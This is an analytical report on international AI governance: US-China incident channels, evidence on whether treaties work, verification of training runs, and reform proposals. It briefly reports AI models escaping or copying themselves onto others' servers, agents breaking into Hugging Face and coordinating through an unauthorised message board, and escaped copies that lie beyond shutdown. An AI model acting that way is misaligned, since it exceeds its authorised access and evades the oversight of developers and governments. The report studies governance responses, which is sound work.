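If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also follow up on reports from other sources and ask a government to verify them. It can declare an international emergency and recommend measures, but it can't impose them or send investigators into a country uninvited.

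On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found an online notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. It declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisers had split over whether to do so. In 2021, an independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. The panel was more critical of the many governments that waited in February 2020 to see what would happen, even though the WHO had already issued its highest alert.

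The regulations also do little to protect a government that reports promptly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Such restrictions give governments a reason to delay reporting. States strengthened the regulations in 2024, but the United States rejected the changes and left the WHO in January 2026.

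Officials can answer the four questions in the health rules before they know what caused an outbreak. That feature would suit AI well, because the Californian developer can't tell whether it has to report the incident until it knows how its model escaped.

Both systems benefit from evidence that governments can't easily hide. Radiation drifts across borders to other countries' detectors, and patients turn up in hospitals. A copied AI model leaves little for outsiders to notice, and most of the victims who could be reached after the 2026 testing incidents learned of them from the developers. A similar notification rule for AI would therefore depend much more on the honesty of the government and company involved.

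### The channel between the United States and China

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays CNN reporting that, in spring 2026, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

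CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials, but kept export controls on chips out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Neither government has linked the proposal to the ship, and they had been discussing AI for months. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

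Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington later that September to set up a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' published wording, which is nearly identical, although the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

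By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the recipient of a warning should do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If the third country in the exercise were China, its officials might suspect that an American request to delete a model from a server in Shanghai was an attempt to cover up a failed spying operation.

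"Incident" needs a definition, because existing counts differ widely. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites OECD data showing more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024. Huxiu cites a Stanford count of 362 for 2025 and a British count of 1,664 cases of AI out of control by August 2026. A channel that carried thousands of alerts a year would be useless in an emergency. According to Huxiu, the United States and China have not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

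The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks. China's account of the meeting does not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But humans were involved throughout the cargo ship incident and still nearly boarded the ship. The senior analyst prevented the boarding by checking the report, and a promise of human involvement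 does not require such a check.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China still wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The UN's new AI bodies, however, are poorly suited to emergencies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish short briefs on fast-moving issues, but the Global Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. A direct line between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would be much faster, provided that both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

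## Do international agreements work, and why do these ones stall?

Researchers have found no measurable effect from many kinds of treaty, but a few treaties have worked very well. Talks on AI, cyber and space stall mainly because the governments with the strongest capabilities expect to lose more than they gain from binding limits. Consensus rules, weak verification and powerful companies make agreement harder, but none of them explains the stall in all three fields.

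### What the statistics show

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in *PNAS* of research on whether treaties work. Over ten years the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, but only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team analysed 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

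The studies measured different things, such as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A value near zero means the effect could easily be due to chance. The team had published its planned comparisons in advance, in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to pick convenient ones afterwards.

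Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may join such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

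Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. The team defined enforcement as a specific penalty that a court, committee or other authority can impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because large consensus talks weaken the terms. The effects were largest around the time of signing, which Poirier and Hoffman interpret to mean that negotiating and signing a treaty may matter more than its later legal force.

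This evidence against security treaties is weaker than it looks. A z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Economists have decades of trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while wars are rare. Nearly every country has joined some of the main security treaties, so researchers have few non-members for comparison. The review also left out treaties between two countries, including the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedent for a US–Chinese deal on AI. Even the enforcement finding is open to doubt, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

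Better methods could also make treaties look less effective. *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) warns that when ratifications and human rights both follow long-term trends, researchers may credit a treaty with improvements that would have happened anyway.

A more recent study is more encouraging about environmental institutions. In *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt (2026) found in data from 2008 to 2018 that international environmental organisations that meet their stated objectives also tend to achieve measurable environmental improvements. This correlation may arise partly because some problems are easier to solve than others.

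*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) classifies 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and counts agreements without measuring their effects, but it shows how unusual the 1990s were for independent verification.

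### Four treaties compared

| Treaty | Start of talks to entry into force | Checks | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1986–1989 | National reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | Every UN member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980–1997 | International inspectors | Nearly every state, but not Egypt, Israel or North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–1975 | No inspectors | Nearly every state, but not Israel |
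| Mine Ban Treaty | 1996–1999 | National reports | About 160 states, but not the United States, Russia or China |

Countries have phased out more than 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol covers, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. The protocol barred members from trading CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, with countries that stayed out. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that this put more pressure on outsiders each time a country joined. Rich members also helped poorer ones pay for the change, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, without another round of ratification. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it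 to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Orbital debris resembles ozone depletion because it damages something all countries use, and anyone with good instruments can measure it. Frontier AI, like CFC production, depends on a small number of suppliers, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a government that gives up a powerful AI model can't buy a safer substitute that does the same work, as refrigerator makers could when they gave up CFCs. Cyber operations have no visible effect on a shared resource and don't depend on a small group of suppliers.

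The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer, partly because negotiators had to work out how foreign inspectors could visit factories without learning trade secrets. Its members have since destroyed all 72,304 metric tons of chemical weapons they declared, the Arms Control Association reports. But inspection didn't prevent all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and appeared to have given up its weapons by 2016, but investigators later proved it had used them several times since 2014, according to SIPRI. In December 2024, after Syria's government fell, the inspectors' organisation estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained there (Nuclear Threat Initiative).

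A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Nobody had ever carried one out, according to a 2021 source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Governments may fear that they would be embarrassed if an inspection found nothing, or that the other side would demand one in return.

Chemical plants and AI data centres are both mostly privately owned and have many legitimate uses. An inspector can test a chemical, but a server looks the same whether it is running a weather forecast or training a model to write malware. Inspectors can't reach satellites after launch.

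Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention much faster, without an inspectorate. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* explains that some powerful countries considered chemical and biological weapons less effective than others they had, which made checks less essential. Only the chemical convention has monitoring, because armies saw chemical weapons as more useful in battle. The Soviet Union then violated the biological convention on a large scale. Member states later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

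The same article argues that the biological ban has still been useful, because scientists can't admit to working on the weapons and almost no government claims to have any. Cyber operations resemble biological weapons research more than chemical weapons, because a small team can prepare an attack with ordinary equipment and much of the work looks like defensive research. But governments routinely use cyber operations, so a ban would lack the stigma that supports the biological convention.

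In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed one fourteen months later. The ban's members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The largest military powers have not joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia.

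Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route, but they would be asking states to give up more. Most armies in the 1990s could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas the military value of autonomous drones is still growing.

### Does the consensus rule cause the deadlock?

If the consensus rule were the main cause, talks should succeed once a majority can outvote the objectors, and several have. The Arms Trade Treaty passed by a vote in the General Assembly after three states had blocked it, and the landmine negotiators could also have voted if needed. In 2007 another group of governments left the CCW to ban cluster munitions. Tefera and colleagues report that these governments agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups, and that the resulting treaty has 111 signatories.

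The same problem occurs in talks unrelated to new weapons. Negotiations on a plastics treaty, also conducted by consensus, broke down in 2025. IISD's *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025* also describes plans for a conference on fossil fuels outside the formal UN process, which suggests that other governments have lost patience with that process.

Consensus rules can still produce agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention came out of the Conference on Disarmament, which has one of the strictest consensus rules in the UN, and the UN's 2015 cyber norms were also a consensus text. Majority votes haven't produced much restraint in space, where 155 states called for an end to destructive anti-satellite missile tests but China, Russia and India haven't promised to stop them.

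The rule explains why a treaty supported by 98 states could not go ahead at the CCW's 2026 conference, and why texts that do pass are often weak. But the strongest states would stay outside a treaty adopted without them for other reasons. The United States, Russia and China did not sign the ban on cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war.

### Rivalry between great powers

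Agreements should be hardest to reach when the leading states are most hostile to each other. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that Russia had already stopped allowing inspections in 2023. Mutual suspicion also helps explain why the space talks have stalled, since each side prefers rules that would restrain the other.

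However, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. States made no verified arms agreements in the 2000s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were mostly better than during much of the Cold War. Their 2002 nuclear arms treaty had no inspections of its own. Friendlier governments may see less need to check on one another, so hostility can be a reason to agree on verification as well as an obstacle to it.

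A more useful comparison is between rivals that are equally vulnerable and rivals that are not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of these works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

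By this comparison, AI is closer to 1946 than to 1968. The United States has far more computing power than China, so China would see a freeze as permanent second place, while American leaders may see little reason to give up their lead. The two governments are more likely to agree on keeping powerful models away from criminals, because neither would have to give up its own models. The presidents' 2026 agreement on a channel for AI incidents fits this pattern, since it didn't reduce either side's capabilities.

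*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* argues that the strongest states rarely accept arms control that would reduce their own power. This is a better explanation than rivalry for why adversaries sometimes resist the same rules, since even rivals can share an interest in keeping their military options open. The United States and Russia both voted against a call to negotiate on autonomous weapons in October 2026, and both had opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command the year before.

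This explanation has limits too. The United States gave up its chemical weapons, and less powerful states also delay. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires fairly little of its signatories, many of them friendly democracies, yet only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. Ordinary parliamentary delay and low political priority probably explain more of this than any contest for power.

### Breaches that nobody can see

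If verification were the main obstacle, states would agree on rules whose violation is easy to detect and avoid the rest. AI fits this prediction well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, such as satellite photographs. Methods for working out what happens inside AI models don't yet give results that experts generally accept as conclusive.

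Proving compliance can also threaten a country's security, because it requires openness. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is rare. An inspector who confirms that a satellite carries no weapon may also learn how to disable it. An inspection of a data centre could expose model weights or military work.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause work on frontier AI while their computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could catch up or pull ahead by secretly restarting, and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch the leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it restarted two years later.

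The shorter the warning, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, that monitoring would cost more than one of the countries gained from cooperating, so the pause would no longer be worth keeping. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out a deal from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about national interests that nobody can measure, and the model leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Still, the model shows why cheap monitoring is so valuable.

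Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that dangerous AI may need less computing power over time. More people could then break an agreement, and controls designed for a few large data centres could stop working.

Governments have signed treaties they could not verify, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They still have not agreed on a treaty against destructive anti-satellite tests, even though radar can track the debris. The difficulty of verification therefore explains the absence of strict limits on AI and cyber weapons better than it explains the lack of progress in space.

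Detecting a violation also doesn't ensure compliance. Wasil and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing dual-use technologies* that many international bodies have no direct enforcement powers and rely on other institutions to act. For example, the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent about a decade trying to bring Syria into compliance without success. The new Syrian government promised full cooperation in 2025.

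### Companies that governments depend on

Another explanation is that governments can't promise much because private companies make the important decisions. Chesterman argues that a few firms control the chokepoints of frontier AI, which are computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. He points out that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their own technology laws comply with international human rights law, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights.

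If this is the main obstacle, talks should be hardest where companies own the technology and oppose limits, and easier where governments own it. Civilian AI fits this pattern, as do large satellite constellations, whose operators compete to launch first. Military talks don't fit it, because governments direct the cyber units, buy the autonomous weapons and decide whether to fire missiles at satellites, yet they have still struggled to agree on binding limits.

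Companies have also helped treaties succeed. Chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention on inspections, and CFC makers came to accept limits as they developed substitutes. Firms are more likely to support a common rule when it also binds their competitors. An AI company might accept a delay that applied to every developer but resist one that applied only to itself.

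Governments also keep more power than this explanation suggests. US export controls limit who can buy advanced chips, and in January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it. That was more a political choice than a sign that the government lacked the power to restrict the companies.

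### Can a patchwork of institutions improve itself?

Scholars also disagree about whether having many overlapping institutions is part of the problem. The theory of regime complexes goes back to a 2004 article by Kal Raustiala and David Victor about plant genetic resources, which several bodies governed under conflicting rules. A decision in one body could undermine or change the rules in another.

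Matthijs Maas applies this theory to AI in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). As Chesterman describes the book, Maas rejects the search for a single institutional blueprint and sees advantages in a fragmented system. Different bodies can experiment, learn from one another and reflect the values of different countries, and one failure need not stop work elsewhere. Smaller, like-minded groups can also settle norms that others adopt later, although this may fragment the system further. European law's adoption of the OECD's definition of an AI system is a good example of one body learning from another.

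Chesterman replies that institutional design can't be separated from power. He counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in Maas's book and argues that the word hides the differences between states, international bodies and companies. Each has a different kind of power and may have little reason to use it for a shared purpose. An institution may learn exactly what rule is needed and still lack the power to impose it. Chesterman also doubts that everyone has the time this learning takes.

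Chesterman also argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. He accepts that governments sometimes act quickly without a disaster on that scale, as they did in Montreal.

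But a crisis doesn't guarantee a good result. Hatz describes the years after 1945 as a rare period when leaders seriously considered giving up national control of atomic weapons, but the proposals failed. Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics weakened support. Proposals made after an AI disaster could fail too, particularly if governments suspected one another of causing it.

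Chesterman is more persuasive about binding limits on frontier AI, because Maas's examples of learning don't show how a reluctant power would come to accept such limits. Maas is more persuasive about the years between crises, because a patchwork could develop ideas and institutions during that time, even if it can't force anyone to use them. Governments responding to an emergency usually draw on what already exists, as the negotiators after Chernobyl drew on guidelines issued the year before.

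A less hopeful view is that fragmentation suits powerful states because it lets them choose where to negotiate. The law professor Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued in 2007 that such states prefer narrow, separate institutions because weaker states find it harder to form coalitions across them. A powerful government can also move a subject to another forum when it dislikes how talks are going. Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention and later promoted a cybercrime treaty at the UN. The United States rejects global governance of AI but builds coalitions on chips and AI growth, while China has founded its own AI organisation.

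Weaker states can change forums too, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, and they have used General Assembly votes to keep autonomous weapons on the agenda. But strong states gain more from being able to choose the forum. The United States can offer members of its coalition access to advanced technology. A group of small countries that wrote its own treaty on frontier AI would have few developers to regulate and little to offer the countries that have more of them.

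## Which reforms are proposed, and would they close the gaps?

Governments have mostly taken up the least demanding reforms. Leaders have signed declarations on AI safety, and UN members have agreed to discuss frameworks for space traffic. They have not begun negotiating inspections of AI data centres or limits on the number of satellites in an orbit. Some of the more ambitious proposals could close gaps, particularly in verification, but only if the United States and China accepted them.

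| Proposal | Main test it would help meet | Furthest step by governments, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines for AI | Obligation | Political statements on nuclear and military decisions |
| Framework convention on AI | Obligation | Singapore and Türkiye raised the idea at the UN |
| International AI agency | Verification | Leaders from 20 countries asked UN members to explore one |
| Chips in exchange for inspections | Verification | National export controls only |
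| Cyber norms for military AI | Adaptation | A study by the UN's disarmament research institute |
| Scheduled technical updates | Adaptation | In use for chemical weapons, shipping and radio, but not for AI |
| Agreements among willing states and firms | Participation | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
| Space traffic body | Coverage | Agreement in 2024 to discuss frameworks at COPUOS |
| Limits on the use of orbits | Coverage | None for low orbits |

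### Red lines and a framework convention

Red lines are bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI, whatever their benefits. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former presidents, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. It suggested banning AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, among other things. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

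Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more modest proposal at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Nearly every state has already promised in the Biological Weapons Convention not to develop these weapons by any method, so the ban would add little to governments' duties. It would add more if it also required governments to make developers test whether their models can help develop such weapons and block that ability.

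Such a line is hard to draw in biology, because much of the knowledge that helps make a vaccine also helps make a weapon. Regulators could instead use an agreed test, such as a set of dangerous requests that a model must refuse. The test would soon be out of date, so the agreement would need a quick way to replace it.

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Like the ozone agreements, the convention would start with a broad framework and leave specific duties to later protocols. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

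The protocols might come late or never. States adopted the climate change convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005, and the United States never joined it. Even a bare convention has a good reason to exist, because it provides staff, regular meetings and shared data that states would otherwise have to organise during a crisis. But members of the climate convention never agreed on a general voting rule, so they still decide most questions by consensus. An AI convention would need a voting rule in its original text.

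On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which need not be a treaty. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't afford these things (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Guterres wants states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. One candidate for the job has called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

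### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency with a similar double role. Each government would regulate its own developers. The agency would align national rules, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and moving on to trial inspections of data centres.

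The idea has political support, though less than some reports suggest. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability, although Garekar describes the document as a call for binding international oversight. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China.

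Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. It gives negotiators concepts for discussing rivalry, and when a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI, understanding why is useful too.

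Hatz's defence justifies using the IAEA as an analogy for thinking about AI governance, but it doesn't show that a copy of the agency would work. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers have volunteered some civilian sites. If an AI agency followed the same pattern, it could inspect a data centre in Kenya, but it could inspect the leading developers in the United States and China only if those countries volunteered their sites.

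### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to give governments a reason to join. A country could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Members would give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits.

This is more practical than it sounds because the AI chip supply chain depends on so few companies. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the civil goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

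This kind of bargain would let the countries that make or control chips decide who else can have them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in their report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, argue that existing export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Supporters can answer that export controls exclude countries because of who they are, whereas this agreement would admit any country that accepted the rules. That distinction is fair for Brazil or Kenya, but it is less likely to persuade China, which would depend on its rivals for chips and has strong reason to make its own. The United States would also have to accept inspections, or the agreement would look like another form of export control.

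### How inspectors could check a training run

A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it leaves more traces than most software work. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, monitoring sites that hold declared chips, and finding undeclared chips.

Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They could later confirm that it was still there by measuring how quickly it answered messages from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as novel but not invasive, and suggests trying such methods on export controls first, where they would be useful even if no AI treaty followed.

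At a registered site, cameras and meters would record the chips' power use and network traffic, because these differ between a large training run and thousands of people using a chatbot. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared computation to check whether the results match. If doubts remained, the operator could switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Physical inspection needs no new technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

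Undeclared sites are the hardest part. Ten thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. A computer program that searched such images found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling used in hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records also work better for finding large sites. About 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than a tenth of a megawatt.

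How much this matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three possible limits on the size of a training run, assuming each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, or 40 per cent of its maximum.

| Limit (total calculations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
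| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to prohibit AI training above a compute limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations. A hidden site would have to be very large to exceed the highest limit in a reasonable time, but a site too small for satellites to pick out could exceed the lowest in a month.

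A limit on the computing used to train a model would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous ability by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need little more than 10²⁴ in four years. The original limit would no longer cover such a model, and enforcing a lower one would mean finding far smaller sites. Developers are also learning to spread training over distant computers, which would make the sites smaller still.

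Deliberate concealment makes this worse. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be hard to hide. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Many of the others are probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Even a small hidden site could help a country evade restrictions on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could carry out prohibited research on secret computers and then use the results in a large training run at a monitored site. Inspectors might detect this by reviewing the training methods and data, but these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. One study that Hatz reviews found a similar problem in nuclear safety, where governments shared complex technology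 only when they trusted each other a great deal.

Inspectors could probably already verify a limit on the largest training runs if governments let them in, but they couldn't be sure of catching a determined state that needed only a few thousand chips.

### Rules that can change in time

*From Cyberspace to AI* (September 2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber norms, including on accountability and confidence-building. Some of the norms would need few changes. A government that promises not to damage hospitals through hacking can promise the same about AI-guided operations, and the directory of crisis contacts could list officials responsible for military AI. The norm on reporting software flaws is harder to transfer, because a weakness in a targeting model may have no simple fix and an army would rarely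 want to reveal it.

Military AI has no standard for condemning misconduct that is as widely accepted as the cyber norms, though sceptics can argue that those norms have not stopped determined attackers. Extending them to military AI would be an easy improvement because no army would have to fear it, but for the same reason its effect would be small. UNIDIR is also developing voluntary guidelines for companies in its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, which covers design, data, testing and maintenance.

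Standing expert bodies can work faster than diplomats. The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on AI agents in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The brief described how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the panel can't change rules, and governments can ignore it.

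Some older treaties provide a way to turn expert advice into law. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Governments revise the ITU's radio regulations at conferences every three or four years. An AI treaty could use the same design. Its main text would set a permanent duty to test dangerous models, and an annex that members update every year would list the tests.

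Critics usually object that governments would be accepting rules they had not yet seen, without their parliaments' approval. Most such treaties address this by letting a state opt out of an update. That would be a serious drawback for AI, because an opt-out by the United States or China would exempt many of the leading developers.

Scheduled updates are also fast only by treaty standards. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichoks to its lists of controlled chemicals in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double seven times in that period. An annual update would be much better, though it would still have to describe dangers in general terms to avoid falling behind.

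### Willing governments and companies

Governments that can't get every country to agree can begin with those that do, as they did with landmines. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and both groups want to agree on how to classify and report serious incidents.

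The declaration has many loopholes. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the promise about shutdowns doesn't help with a copy that has already escaped to someone else's servers. The US and Chinese governments, Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories.

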